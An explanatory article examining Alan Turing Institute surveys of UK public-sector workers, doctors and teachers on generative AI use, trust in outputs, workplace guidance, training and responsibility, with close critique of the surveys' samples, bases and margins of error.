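# What UK public-sector workers told Saba Esnaashari and colleagues about trust, risk and guidance on generative AI

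## The 2023 survey: most users trusted the outputs, few had clear guidance

Saba Esnaashari is a data scientist who has worked in the AI for Public Services team at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023 she and her colleagues have published four surveys in which they asked public-sector workers about generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images on request). The questions covered whether workers use these tools, how far they trust the results, what worries them and whether they have any rules to follow.

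Esnaashari studied computer science and then economics, according to Terrapinn's speaker page *Saba Esnaashari*. The findings are the work of her team, led by Jonathan Bright, which studies where public bodies can use AI responsibly and efficiently. She is third of six authors on *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (2024), by Bright, Enock and colleagues, which covers the 2023 survey. She is first author of *Exploring doctors' perspectives on generative-AI and diagnostic-decision-support systems* (2025) and of a four-region study, *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026). She is second author of *Understanding the Impacts of Generative AI Use on Children* (2025), by Hashem, Esnaashari and colleagues, which includes a survey of teachers.

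A central body usually introduces government technology by defining a problem, then buying and installing a system. But anyone with an internet connection could use a generative AI tool like ChatGPT to draft a work email, often for free. The team calls this bottom-up adoption, meaning that workers start using a tool without their employer buying or introducing it.

Civil servants were using generative AI too, and in June 2023 the UK government published its *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* (2023). The government encouraged officials to explore the tools but told them never to enter sensitive or personal data, because it had no oversight of what happened to the data afterwards. It also warned of bias and of false information stated confidently. Officials had to check every fact, cite the tool in a footnote and answer for their own actions. Nurses, teachers and paramedics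 are not civil servants, so for most of the people in the 2023 survey any rules had to come from elsewhere.

### Who answered, and which questions they saw

Bright and colleagues ran the survey online in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. The 938 people who completed it worked in five fields: 228 in the NHS, 220 in schools, 187 in universities, 160 in social care and 143 in the emergency services. Two-thirds were women and 84% lived in England. They had spent about 11 years in their profession on average, ranging from under a year to 48.

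All the respondents came through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to answer surveys, here at about £20 an hour. Prolific's members are not a random sample of any workforce. They chose to join and spend spare time answering surveys online, so they probably come across new software earlier than colleagues who don't. Bright and colleagues acknowledge this bias but don't estimate its size. The researchers also knew only which field each person worked in, not their job. A "schools" respondent might teach eight-year-olds or run the payroll. They quote one IT technician who used ChatGPT to answer customers' queries, a job most readers wouldn't picture when they hear that public service professionals use AI.

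The questionnaire covered three types of AI: generative AI; decision-support AI, which predicts, recommends or ranks to help a person decide (a hospital triage tool, for instance); and perceptive AI, which processes images or sound (as in facial recognition at a passport gate). For each type, respondents read a short definition and said whether they knew of such systems in their area of work. Those who did then said whether they used one themselves.

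Respondents' answers determined which questions they saw next. People who used generative AI saw three statements about it, on trust, workplace guidance and whether it had changed the scope of their work. People who used any type of AI saw four more, on whether they understood how the system worked, whether it made them more productive, whether they understood its risks and whether they knew who was accountable for its outputs. Those who used several types answered these four about the type they used most. Only the closing questions, on bureaucracy, job loss and the future of public services, went to all 938 respondents.

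So the percentages in the paper have different bases. A base is the group of people on whom a percentage is calculated, and here it matters more than usual, because the smallest of the main bases is less than a quarter of the largest. The main results, with the wording from the appendix that Bright and colleagues supply, are these:

| Question or statement | Who answered it | Result |
|---|---|---|
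| Uses a generative AI system at work | Those who knew of such systems in their area of work; reported as a share of all 938 respondents | 22% |
| "I trust the outputs given by the generative AI systems I use" | The 209 generative AI users | 61% agreed |
| "My workplace has clear guidance on how to use generative AI systems" | The 209 generative AI users | 32% agreed |
| "I understand the risks associated with using this AI system" in daily work | Users of any AI, about the type they used most; reported for generative AI users | "a large majority" agreed |
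| "I understand who is held accountable for outputs made by AI systems" used at work | Users of any AI, about the type they used most; reported for generative AI users | 53% agreed |
| "I am concerned that AI will eventually replace my current job" | All 938 respondents | 16% agreed |

Bright and colleagues present the 53% in the accountability row as a finding about systems like ChatGPT, but the statement did not mention ChatGPT or generative AI. Only 306 people used any AI, yet the three groups of users add up to 381, so between 38 and 75 people used more than one type. A few of them may have been thinking of a triage tool when they answered.

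A version of the paper came out in 2025 in the journal *Digital Government: Research and Practice*. When Esnaashari and colleagues cite that version in 2026, they give the same figures as the January 2024 text for generative AI use, workplace guidance, fear of job loss, and uptake in social care and the emergency services. They do not repeat the 61% or 53% figures, so the January 2024 text is the source for those two.

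### Heavy use in education, much less elsewhere

Use of generative AI varied widely between workplaces around the 22% average. In universities, 36% of respondents used it, as did 30.5% in schools, compared with 17% in the NHS, 12% in the emergency services and 11% in social care. These percentages correspond to roughly 68, 67, 39, 17 and 18 people, which add up to the 209 users. Nearly two-thirds of the users therefore worked in education, although education workers made up well under half of the sample.

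The headline figure of 22% is the share of all respondents, not adjusted for the size of each workforce, and the NHS employs far more people than universities do. Bright and colleagues also note that UK universities are not entirely public sector. Without the university respondents, the share of users drops to about 19%. That is still high for a consumer product one year old, and higher than the shares using decision-support AI (10%) or perceptive AI (9%), both of which had been around for much longer.

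Men were about 50% more likely than women to use generative AI, and people under 30 were about three times as likely as people over 60. Years in the job made no difference once the team took age into account. Almost 60% of users used the tools daily or weekly. Of the 209 users, 132 said they used ChatGPT, and 5% named Google's Bard, the next most common. People used generative AI to draft emails, write up reports, make lesson materials and help with code.

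Only 16% of respondents feared for their jobs. They were spread evenly between users and non-users of generative AI, and the figure was highest in universities, at 25%. The survey statement was about AI in general and the respondent's own current job, so a person could disagree with it and still expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in their profession.

Most respondents (76%) agreed that the UK was missing out on chances to use AI in public services. NHS workers estimated that they spent almost half their week on bureaucracy and thought that AI, used well, could bring this below 30%, saving about a day a week. This saving is a hope rather than a measured result, though users expected larger savings than non-users did.

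### How the base gets lost

The paper's abstract gives no base for the 61% who trusted the outputs. It attributes the 32% who reported clear workplace guidance to "respondents", which readers will naturally take to mean all 938 people surveyed. Whittaker repeated both figures in that form in *Generative AI is already widespread in the public sector*, a law firm's summary. Only 209 people saw these questions. About 127 of them agreed that they trusted the outputs, and about 67 agreed that their workplace had clear guidance, which is 14% and 7% of everyone surveyed. These lower percentages aren't better statistics than the published ones, since the other 729 people never saw the questions, but they show how misleading it is to apply the published figures to the whole sample.

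Two unrelated figures are also easy to confuse because both appear as 32%. About 32% of those who answered the guidance question said they had clear guidance. About 33% of all respondents used some form of AI, which Esnaashari and colleagues later give as 32%.

Even the people who ran the survey sometimes make mistakes in describing its results. In eolas Magazine's *Harnessing AI for better public service delivery*, Bright recalls that nearly a third of school respondents used generative AI daily, but in the paper 30.5% is the share who used it at all. Bright and colleagues also write that more than 80% of respondents in social care said AI enhanced their productivity, but only those who already used some kind of AI were shown that statement.

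### What 209 users can support

If the 209 users were a random sample of all generative AI users in these five fields, which is a generous assumption, the 95% margin of error for the trust figure would be 1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39 ÷ 209), or 6.6 percentage points. The true share could plausibly be from 54% to 68%. The same calculation gives a range of about 26% to 38% for the guidance figure. Chance alone therefore doesn't undermine the claims that most users trusted the outputs and that only a minority reported clear guidance. But the accountability figure of 53% could be anything from 46% to 60%, so it is better read as "about half" than as "most".

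The survey included too few users to rank the professions by trust. Bright and colleagues report that more than 60% of users trusted the outputs in every field except universities. But with only 17 users in the emergency services and 18 in social care, one changed answer would move either result by nearly 6 points, and the margin of error is around 23 points either way. Even the university figure, based on about 68 users, has a margin of about 12 points. These differences are too uncertain to support the explanation that academics use the tools most and so have learned to doubt them.

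These margins cover only random sampling error, not the bias from how people joined Prolific. A larger sample from the same platform would have the same bias.

A deeper difficulty comes from putting the trust question to users alone. Take two teachers who try ChatGPT in the spring. One asks it for a history worksheet, finds two wrong dates and never opens it again. The other gets a decent worksheet and carries on. In November the satisfied teacher answers the trust question, while the disappointed one says that she does not use generative AI and moves on to the next page. A colleague who distrusted the whole idea from the start drops out in the same way. The more that distrust keeps people away from the tools, the more trusting the remaining users will look. (Not every disappointed teacher would have vanished: people who said they used the tools could still answer that they had done so "only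 once or twice before".)

Trust across the whole sample could range from 14%, if none of the 729 people outside the user group trusted generative AI, to 91%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the trust data cannot narrow the range. A question that everyone answered offers some indirect evidence. Among generative AI users, 86% were optimistic that AI would improve public services, compared with 72% of the rest. Optimism about public services is not the same as trust in a chatbot's output, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if people who distrusted the tools were less likely to use them. It would also appear if using the tools made people more optimistic, and a survey taken at a single time cannot separate the two explanations.

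It made sense not to ask non-users about "the generative AI systems I use", but the survey should have asked them why they didn't use any.

The statement about trust did not specify a task or mention checking the output, which the UK government had told civil servants to do. A social worker may trust ChatGPT to make an email politer but not to explain the law on child protection. A user who reads every line before sending it and a user who pastes the answer straight into a report could both tick "agree". So 61% is not the share of workers who relied on unchecked outputs, and it would be wrong to call the figure alarming on its own. The large majority who said that they understood the risks calls for similar caution, because they were judging their own understanding and the team had no test to compare it with.

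The guidance result is also imprecise. Respondents could strongly agree, agree, neither agree nor disagree, disagree, strongly disagree or say that they did not know. Bright and colleagues write that most professionals felt the guidance was not clear, but the published figure shows only that 32% agreed it was. The other 68% includes people who had no opinion or did not know, as well as those who disagreed. The figure also doesn't separate workers whose employers had issued no guidance from those whose employers had issued long, unreadable guidance, though employers would need to address these problems differently.

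### Whether unclear rules hold people back

Because the users were so positive, Bright and colleagues see a chance for the public sector to spread the tools more widely. They suggest that some jobs may not suit generative AI, and that some workers may hesitate to use it because the public dislikes the idea of AI replacing professional judgement. They add that unclear responsibility and a perceived lack of guidance "could be a further factor blocking uptake".

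It can be hard to tell who is responsible for an error in AI-generated text. When a patient receives such a text, one company may have trained the model, another may have built it into an office product, a hospital may have licensed that product, and a member of staff may have typed the request. Any of the four might be at fault if the text is wrong. A cautious nurse who cannot tell whether she would be blamed has a good reason to write the letter herself. The government had at least said that civil servants who use these tools are responsible for their own actions, but this leaves largely unclear what obligations the employer or the supplier has to them.

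However, the data don't show that a lack of clear guidance holds back uptake. The team asked about guidance only among people already using generative AI, and about accountability only among people already using AI of some kind, so the answers came from workers whom the uncertainty had not stopped. Two-thirds of the generative AI users had gone ahead even though they could not say that their workplace had clear guidance. Showing that its absence blocks uptake would require asking non-users, or comparing workplaces that have rules with workplaces that do not. The team found UK use at 55% by March 2025, though on a differently composed sample, which also suggests that any effect of missing guidance was weak.

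Bright and colleagues suggest that workers were so optimistic about generative AI because nobody had imposed it on them. They could fit it to their own needs, whereas with older systems they had to work in one set way. If an employer approves a tool and lists its permitted uses, workers lose some of that freedom, and strict rules might well reduce use.

Stopping thousands of people from each making up their own rules is a better reason for guidance than increasing uptake. Bright and colleagues warn that adoption may become chaotic, with different people using the same tool in different ways, and that this could undermine the public sector's duties on equality. Two families with the same problem might get different treatment because one caseworker drafts assessments with ChatGPT and the other does not. This concern applies even if no non-users are waiting for permission, and the 32% figure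 is directly relevant to it because the people who most need rules are those already using the tools.

Esnaashari and colleagues conclude that the public sector "urgently needs to develop more systematic methods" for taking advantage of generative AI, but they leave those methods mostly unspecified. The paper has no model policy, no training plan and no proposal for who should be responsible for a bad output. The most concrete choice they present to government is whether to invest in its own language models, built on open-source technology, or to buy from technology companies and accept that a few firms may gain a hold over the state's productivity.

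## Doctors: little training and doubt about who is responsible

The Turing team's second survey covered only doctors, so the team could recruit participants without Prolific. It contacted about 30,000 doctors chosen at random from the UK register kept by the General Medical Council (GMC), which also sets the standards doctors must meet. Between December 2023 and January 2024, 929 of them completed a questionnaire that took about 15 minutes.

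The questions distinguished generative AI from diagnostic decision-support systems, which identify medical conditions or predict a patient's risk, and from systems that help run a hospital or surgery efficiently, for instance by predicting missed appointments. In the previous 12 months, 29% of the doctors had used AI of some kind. Diagnostic decision-support systems were used by 16%, and the same share used generative AI, close to the 17% of NHS staff who used it in the 2023 survey. In radiology 48% of doctors had used AI, compared with 11% in psychiatry.

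### 929 replies from 30,000 doctors

Only about 3% of the doctors replied, which is poor but not unusual for the profession. The GMC's *SoMEP Barometer survey 2025 report* (2026), which covers doctors' working lives, drew on answers from 4,606 of the 99,253 doctors invited (5%). The researchers weighted the answers in both surveys.

Esnaashari and colleagues weighted the replies so that the sample matched the register by age, gender, registration status and the place where doctors took their first medical degree (the UK, the EU or elsewhere). If doctors under 40 were half the register but only a quarter of the replies, for example, each of their replies would have a weight of two and each older doctor's reply a weight of two-thirds.

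Weighting assumes that the young doctors who replied resemble the young doctors who didn't, which is a strong assumption when 97% of the sample didn't reply. If one 35-year-old registrar uses ChatGPT every week and fills in the questionnaire, while another has never used it and deletes the invitation, weighting can make the first doctor's answers count for more but can't recover the second doctor's views. Esnaashari and colleagues acknowledge that doctors interested in AI may have been more willing to take part.

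This could distort the usage figure badly. If AI users were twice as likely to reply as non-users, the survey would show 29% even if only 17% of doctors used AI. The training result is much sturdier, because users and non-users gave similar answers: 17% of users and 10% of non-users said they had had enough training to understand their professional duties. If the true share of users were 17%, the overall training figure would drop only from 12% to about 11%. (A different bias, such as doctors replying because they were annoyed about their lack of training, could still matter.)

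### Few doctors know who answers for a mistake

All 929 doctors saw the statements on responsibility, so these percentages describe the whole sample, unlike most of those from the 2023 survey. Only 12% agreed that they had received enough training to understand their professional responsibilities when using AI, and 70% disagreed. More of them, 44%, said they understood the risks of AI in their own area of practice. But 30% said they understood who is responsible if a decision involving an AI system is wrong, while 51% said they did not.

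Doctors who used AI were somewhat more likely to understand who is responsible for a wrong decision: 37% of the 270 users did, against 28% of non-users. The users' figure is well below the 53% of generative AI users in the 2023 survey who understood who was accountable for outputs, though an "output" may be only an email. Only 8% of generative AI users said they had had enough training on their professional duties, compared with 17% of all AI users, so roughly a quarter of those using other systems must have said so.

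In *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, the GMC, which regulates doctors, holds them responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. Developers, employers and doctors who create, test or update a system remain responsible for that work once it is in use. Like the government's advice to civil servants, this is clearer about the individual's duty than about how to divide the blame. If a radiologist accepts a scan result that misses a clot, the GMC does not say whether the radiologist or the developer bears the larger share. A doctor who knew the GMC's position could therefore still not understand who would be responsible.

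### Self-chosen chatbots and employer-supplied systems

The team also asked AI users about the system they used most often. Answers differed sharply between the 126 users who used diagnostic decision-support most and the 113 who used generative AI most.

| Statement | Generative AI users (113): agree / disagree | Diagnostic decision-support users (126): agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Has had sufficient training on the system | 15% / 45% | 56% / 17% |
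| Understands how to raise concerns about it | 20% / 44% | 44% / 31% |
| Could explain its outputs to patients, if appropriate | 34% / 16% | 70% / 8% |
| The system improves own clinical decisions | 19% / 26% | 62% / 11% |
| The system has increased own productivity | 62% / 9% | 45% / 23% |

The groups are small, but the first three gaps are too large to plausibly be due to chance. The smallest of the three, on raising concerns, is 24 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

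In the row on explaining outputs, half of the generative AI users neither agreed nor disagreed, but the team counted "not applicable" as neutral. A doctor who uses ChatGPT to prepare slides has no output to explain to a patient, so the 34% partly reflects what doctors used the tools for. This explanation applies less well to the training row, since a doctor can need training to write a letter with ChatGPT safely, if only to know which patient details to leave out.

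Who supplied the tool may explain much of the difference. In 2024 the GMC, which had supported the survey, commissioned interviews with 17 of the respondents. The GMC's *Understanding doctors’ experiences of using artificial intelligence (AI) in the UK* reports that doctors who used generative AI had generally sought it out themselves, whereas employers had often introduced the diagnostic systems. When a hospital buys software to read the brain scans of stroke patients, it can tell doctors where to report errors, name someone in the department to deal with problems and make the supplier train the staff. A doctor who opens a free chatbot on her phone gets none of this. She may not want to report a bad answer, since she would have to tell her employer that she was using the chatbot.

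Regulation may widen the gap. The GMC requires doctors to report incidents in which a medical device, including software, puts someone at risk. The UK's medicines and devices regulator usually counts software as a medical device only if its developer claims it is suitable for clinical use. Most chatbots' developers make no such claim, so a doctor could reasonably wonder whether the duty to report covers ChatGPT.

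The survey does not test this interpretation. It compares types of system, not suppliers, and the two types differ in other ways. A tool that marks a suspected clot on a scan does one job, so it is easier to teach and explain than a chatbot that takes questions on any subject. Diagnostic systems are also older, and generative AI users were more often young and male. A fairer test would compare doctors who use the same chatbot, some through an employer's licence and some through their own accounts. That was hard to do in late 2023, before the full rollout of workplace products such as Microsoft's Copilot.

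Even if the interpretation is right, employers need to do more than buy the tool, because fewer than half of the diagnostic users knew how to raise a concern about a system that their employer had probably chosen. In a poll sponsored by Philips, which sells medical technology, 56% of doctors were turning to personal AI tools because workplace systems did not meet their needs, according to pharmaphorum's *Most doctors in UK think AI training is inadequate*.

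### What doctors do when they disagree with the system

The 17 interviewees, seven of them GPs, spoke to the agency Community Research between August and October 2024. All but one still used AI. They saw it as an aid and said they were responsible for every decision they made with its help. Many felt confident overriding a system, and some often did. One GP was content to read a system's advice and reject it because "at least it's asked the question", as Colivicchi reports in *Doctors using AI and seeing benefits, report finds* (2025). On this view, a wrong suggestion does little harm and may prompt a useful check. But in the GMC's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine*, some doctors questioned whether AI made them more efficient, because they doubted the accuracy of diagnostic systems and spent longer checking the results.

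Similarly, only 1% of doctors in the survey said they would follow the AI's recommendation if they disagreed with it. This is somewhat reassuring, but the question only covers cases where the doctor has already formed a different view. The more worrying case is a doctor at the end of a night shift who has no firm opinion and accepts the suggestion, or doesn't notice that it is wrong. Interviewees raised over-reliance and loss of skill as risks.

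The interviewees' confidence about responsibility seems to clash with the survey, in which only 37% of AI users understood who is responsible for a wrong decision. But the 17 interviewees had agreed to a long conversation about AI, so they had probably thought about it more than most. They were also speaking about their own decisions, not about what the hospital or the developer would owe the patient. Some wondered whether responsibility might shift as systems become more sophisticated, and looked to regulators for guidance.

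One GP trainee discussed privacy with supervisors at the surgery before using a chatbot regularly, and decided not to enter names, dates of birth or addresses. This was a sensible precaution, but it depended on the trainee's own initiative.

The interviews also showed that some doctors did not know whether the software they used counted as AI, so the survey may have missed users of systems that run in the background. This would lower the 29% usage figure, while enthusiasts' greater willingness to reply would raise it, and it is not known which effect is larger.

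### The case for training

Esnaashari and colleagues argue that doctors need guidelines and training programmes. They base this partly on the low figures above and partly on an association in the data. Doctors who had received training were more likely to say they knew how to raise concerns, and they reported greater openness with patients. Youmna Hashem, a co-author, argued in Healthcare Management's *Majority of doctors using AI are optimistic about its benefits* that better training would also help doctors feel confident using AI.

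The association does not show that training caused the better understanding. A hospital that trains its staff probably also has a clear reporting procedure, which doctors might learn about outside the training. Keen doctors may both seek out training and read the rules. All the answers are self-reported, so a generally confident person will tend to agree with both statements.

The type of tool could create such a pattern even if training made no difference. If 44% of diagnostic users and 20% of generative AI users knew how to raise concerns, with or without training, most of the trained doctors would still be diagnostic users. Across both groups, 39% of trained doctors would then know how to raise concerns, against 29% of untrained doctors. Adjusting for the type of tool removes this problem, but good employers or keen doctors could still explain the pattern. To find out whether training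 helps, a health service could train some departments a few months before others, in random order, and compare them in the meantime.

The recommendation doesn't depend entirely on that proof. Telling doctors where to report a faulty system takes little effort, and they probably can't report one properly without knowing. But a course can teach them who is responsible only after regulators and lawyers have worked that out.

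### GPs in 2025, and the evidence from 2026

A separate team, Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2025), found even less training among GPs. For *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, they surveyed 1,005 GPs in January 2025 through Doctors.net.uk, a professional network. A quarter had used generative AI in clinical practice. Of these users, 35% had used it to write up appointments and 27% to suggest possible diagnoses. Of all the GPs surveyed, 95% had received no training on these tools from their employer. While 85% said their employer had not encouraged them to use the tools, only 3% reported a ban.

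Most GPs had been neither encouraged nor forbidden to use AI. Charlotte Blease, who led the study, sees the real risk in GPs using AI without training or oversight, according to Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025). The numbers need some qualification because the GPs were volunteers from one website, not a random sample from the register. The training question also covered only courses from an employer, so a GP who had chosen to take an online NHS course could still answer no. And 44% of the respondents were partners, who typically own and run their practices, so a lack of encouragement from "my employer" may mean little in their case.

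GPs who had received training or encouragement used generative AI more, but so did those whose employers had banned it. The bans probably did not increase use. More likely, practices banned the tools after finding out that staff used them, or GPs who used the tools were more likely to notice a ban. Training may not have increased use either.

A year later use had doubled. In January 2026 Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues found that 52% of 1,004 GPs used generative AI in clinical practice (*Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*, 2026). They did not publish new figures on training or employers' attitudes, so it is unclear whether training has kept up. It may be getting harder to tell tools that GPs choose themselves from tools their employers supply, since 41% of users now had software that listens to consultations and writes the notes.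 Among GPs who used generative AI, 47% of the 66 locums, who move from practice to practice, used it for diagnosis, compared with 21% of partners. Locums may be the doctors whom any one employer's training is least likely to reach.

The GMC's recent evidence is mostly about benefits. In its *AI and smarter systems help doctors reclaim time for patients* (2026), more than a quarter of doctors reported changes in the past year that helped them give good care. AI and better patient information systems were among the most cited, though many of the doctors who reported improvements were referring to a new electronic record system in Northern Ireland. The release has no figures on AI training or responsibility.

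Official bodies now agree with the doctors that it is unclear who is responsible. In September 2026 a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare concluded that professionals need clarity about their responsibilities, as Bone reports in *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says* (2026). The government has accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). Also in September, the Professional Standards Authority (PSA), which oversees the health regulators, and 38 regulators and registers committed to developing shared principles for the use of AI (PSA, 2026).

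## Teachers: personal accounts and few school policies

The doctors' survey compared types of AI system but did not cover who had supplied them. The Turing team asked teachers about this in their third survey. Hashem and colleagues ran it as part of a LEGO Group-funded project on children and generative AI, which also included a survey of 780 children and their parents and workshops in two Scottish schools. Many of the questions to teachers were about pupils, but a large part of the survey dealt with the teachers' own work.

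The team recruited 1,001 teachers, including 172 teaching assistants, through Prolific, which had 3,283 suitable members at the time. They set a quota to make 76% of the sample women, as in England's teaching workforce. They could not balance the sample by age, region or type of school, and they did not weight the answers.

Hashem and colleagues probably surveyed the teachers in early 2025, though they give no fieldwork date. Thirty respondents used DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that few people in Britain had heard of before January 2025, and Davies (2025), in *What Does Generative AI Mean for the Children in Our Classrooms?*, called their report new on 9 June.

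Among the teachers surveyed, 66% (661 people) used generative AI for work, mostly ChatGPT. Of these users, 75% planned lessons or did research with it and 63% made classroom materials, but only 4% marked exams. Recruiting through Prolific, whose members may be keener on AI, doesn't seem to have inflated the 66%, since a larger survey found a similar share. *Artificial advantage?* (Latham and Montacute, 2025), a brief for the Sutton Trust, an education charity, reports on more than 10,000 teachers in England polled through Teacher Tapp in April 2025. After weighting, 62% had used AI for work in the past month and only 16% never used it.

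### Knowing, permitting and providing

Of the 661 users, 467 (71%) used a personal account and 171 (26%) had access through their school. The personal account option covered any account not affiliated with the school, including a free one, although Hashem and colleagues call these accounts "licences".

The team then asked the 467 people with personal accounts whether their school was aware that they used generative AI for work. Of these, 64% said yes, 28% said no and 7% preferred not to say. The report presents the 64% as if it covered all users, but the team did not ask the 171 people with school accounts. The 132 teachers who answered no make up 20% of all users.

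A school that knows about a teacher's chatbot has not necessarily allowed it, and a school that allows chatbots may not supply one.

| The school's position | What it means | Result in the teachers' survey |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Someone in charge is aware that the teacher uses AI for work | 64% of the 467 users with personal accounts |
| Permitting | Someone in charge has decided that the teacher may use it, perhaps only for certain tasks | Not asked |
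| Providing | The school supplies the account | 26% of the 661 users |

If a headteacher notices a colleague writing quizzes with ChatGPT and says nothing, nobody has decided whether she may continue, let alone whether she may paste in a pupil's behaviour record. Supplying a tool doesn't settle these questions either. In the interviews for *Relief or displacement?* (2025), one teacher recalled doubting whether MagicSchool, an AI product for schools, was legitimate when it first appeared. Others wanted their school districts to publish a list of approved tools and make clear what was allowed.

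The closest measure of whether schools permit generative AI comes from the Department for Education's *School and college voice*, a panel of teachers in England chosen at random from official staff records. In December 2025, 82% of primary and 78% of secondary teachers had used generative AI in their role. Among those who hadn't, 10% said their school restricted it, which is about 2% of all teachers. Restrictions that stop teachers from using AI therefore seem to be rare, though this figure leaves out anyone who uses it despite a restriction.

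Permission matters partly because the school shares responsibility for mistakes. Latham and Montacute quote government guidance that makes both the professional and "the organisation they belong to" responsible for a finished document, whatever tool produced it. A school can therefore be responsible for a letter to parents that a teacher drafted in an account nobody else knew about.

The other worry is pupils' data. Latham and Montacute warn that personal details typed into a generally available chatbot may appear in its answers to other people. In the Turing survey, 51% of special needs teachers and 48% of teaching assistants said they used generative AI to develop personalised learning plans, compared with 22% of secondary teachers. It is hard to write a useful plan for a particular child without describing the child. The survey can't show how often staff typed pupils' details into personal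 accounts, because the team did not ask what details teachers entered and the report does not show how many of these plans were made with personal accounts.

### Trusting an output you can check

Among the 661 users, 88% felt confident using their main tool, 86% said it made them more productive and 83% said it had a positive effect on their teaching. Only 61% trusted its outputs, the same share as in the 2023 survey.

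A teacher who checks what ChatGPT writes could reasonably give both answers, ticking "agree" for productivity and "disagree" for trust. Suppose a history teacher takes 40 minutes to write a worksheet, but 10 to get one from ChatGPT and read it through. If one draft in three is so bad that she has to start again by hand, the average worksheet takes about 23 minutes. She would save time as long as fewer than three drafts in four were useless.

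As in 2023, she could also agree that she trusted the outputs and still check every line. *Understanding the Practices, Perceptions, and (Dis)Trust of Generative AI among Instructors* (2025), a survey of American university teachers, treats "trust, but verify" as a form of trust. One lecturer in the survey had checked ChatGPT's answers to many simple questions and thought it did a good job with simple facts. In the interviews for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), all six teachers from government schools and all five from private schools would use AI only if they reviewed its work themselves.

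Checking AI output protects pupils better when the teacher knows the subject well. A history teacher will spot a wrong date in a worksheet on the Tudors but may not notice a wrong unit when covering a physics lesson. A teaching assistant may not know whether a suggested strategy suits a child with autism.

The productivity figure is self-reported, but a ten-week trial cited by Latham and Montacute gives it some support. Science teachers who had ChatGPT and a guide to using it spent 31% less time planning lessons than colleagues who used no generative AI. The guide may have contributed to that saving, and most teachers in the Turing survey had no school guidance.

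### Users and non-users

The team put its general questions to all 1,001 teachers, so here the 340 non-users had their say.

| View of AI in teachers' work | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Feels optimistic | 55% | 14% |
| Feels sceptical | 14% | 43% |
| Feels uncertain | 14% | 44% |
| Thinks generative AI can reduce overtime | 85% | 52% |
| Thinks teachers should use it more widely in the classroom | 67% | 31% |

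These gaps are much wider than the 14-point gap in optimism between users and everyone else in the 2023 survey. The question was closer to home this time, and the respondents had to pick "optimistic" from a list of adjectives rather than agree with a statement, so the two results don't show that opinion has polarised. Even among non-users, about half thought that the technology could cut overtime. (The report also gives figures for "concerned", but it describes users as less concerned while printing 31% for them and 11% for non-users. The authors have probably swapped the two.)

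Hashem and colleagues take the pattern as evidence that using generative AI makes people more positive about it. As with the 2023 results, it could just as well be that optimists are more likely to try the tools. And in their own project's Scottish workshops, which involved children rather than adults, a significant number of participants became less positive after trying the tools, especially those who felt that the outputs did not reflect their identity or interests.

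The Department for Education asked teachers who had not used generative AI for their reasons. The two most common were not knowing enough about how it could help in their role (61% of primary teachers and 47% of secondary teachers) and worry about the risks (35% and 47%). School restrictions were a much less common reason than either, though each group had only about 100 teachers. Training might well persuade some of those who did not know enough about the uses to start. For those worried about the risks, a clear account of them might confirm their doubts, which would not mean the training had failed.

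### Few policies, and some of them inadequate

Only 26% of the teachers said their school had a policy or guidance on AI for staff, students or both. The figure was 23% in state schools and 45% in private schools. That gap is too wide to be due to chance, even with only 120 private school teachers in the sample.

Half of the state school teachers and 63% of the private school teachers who were asked considered their school's policy sufficient. Hashem and colleagues don't say who was asked, but presumably it was only teachers whose school had a policy. If so, roughly 12% of all state school teachers surveyed and 28% of all private school teachers surveyed had a policy they considered sufficient. The difference between 50% and 63% could easily be chance, because the private school figure would be based on about 54 people.

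Teachers whose schools had no policy may still have had some guidance, because the Department for Education's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* (2023) had set out a national position for England nearly two years before the survey. But national guidance can't cover which products a particular school has approved or whom its teachers should ask about a doubtful case.

Latham and Montacute asked about something more demanding, a clear staff strategy on AI, and found even less planning. In April 2025, 88% of teachers in England said their school had no such strategy, and 55% said nobody had clear responsibility for monitoring AI use. Only 23% had received formal training in the previous year, and 33% had received no training or support. Formal training was more common among private school teachers (45%) than state school teachers (21%).

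The differences within the state sector are more troubling. In the schools with the most affluent pupils, 26% of teachers had formal training, compared with 18% in the schools with the poorest, yet 61% of teachers in both groups used AI at least monthly. Even in the 4% of schools that required teachers to use AI, 65% of teachers reported no staff strategy.

Latham and Montacute also found that 42% of teachers were very or fairly confident with AI tools, compared with 88% in the Turing survey. Most of the difference is probably because their figure includes teachers who never use AI and doesn't count those who chose the middle option, "somewhat confident", as confident.

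By 2026 more teachers reported policies. For its *State of education* report, the National Education Union surveyed 9,408 members teaching in English state schools in February 2026 and weighted the results to match the workforce. It found that 76% used AI for work, up from 53% a year earlier, and 49% said their school had no AI policy for either staff or students. The union describes this 49% as half of schools, although it is a share of teachers. Another 31% said their school had policies for both groups. Since 66% reported no student policy, about 17% must have had a policy for staff only, so about 48% had some staff policy.

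Much of the apparent rise in the share of state school teachers with any policy, from 23% to 51% in a year, must come from differences between the samples or the questions. In the union's 2025 survey, 66% of members had no student policy, so up to 34% already had one. That is well above the Turing figure of 23% for policies of any kind at around the same time. The union's student figure did not change between 2025 and 2026, while teachers' use of AI rose by 23 percentage points.

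### Licences, training and someone in charge

In their recommendations to policymakers and industry, Hashem and colleagues call for training and resources to help teachers use generative AI safely and confidently. They suggest that policymakers consider paying for institutional licences "when paired with clear guidance on use". They also propose free resources for schools, certification for tools that are safe in classrooms, and government help for state schools to get suitable tools.

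The condition attached to the licences is important because a teacher who moves from her own account to one the school can oversee still has to be told what she may put into it. Hashem and colleagues could have checked whether school accounts came with better guidance by comparing their 171 school-account users with the 467 on personal accounts. They publish no such comparison, so their case for licences is plausible but untested. They also don't say what a school policy should contain or who should write it.

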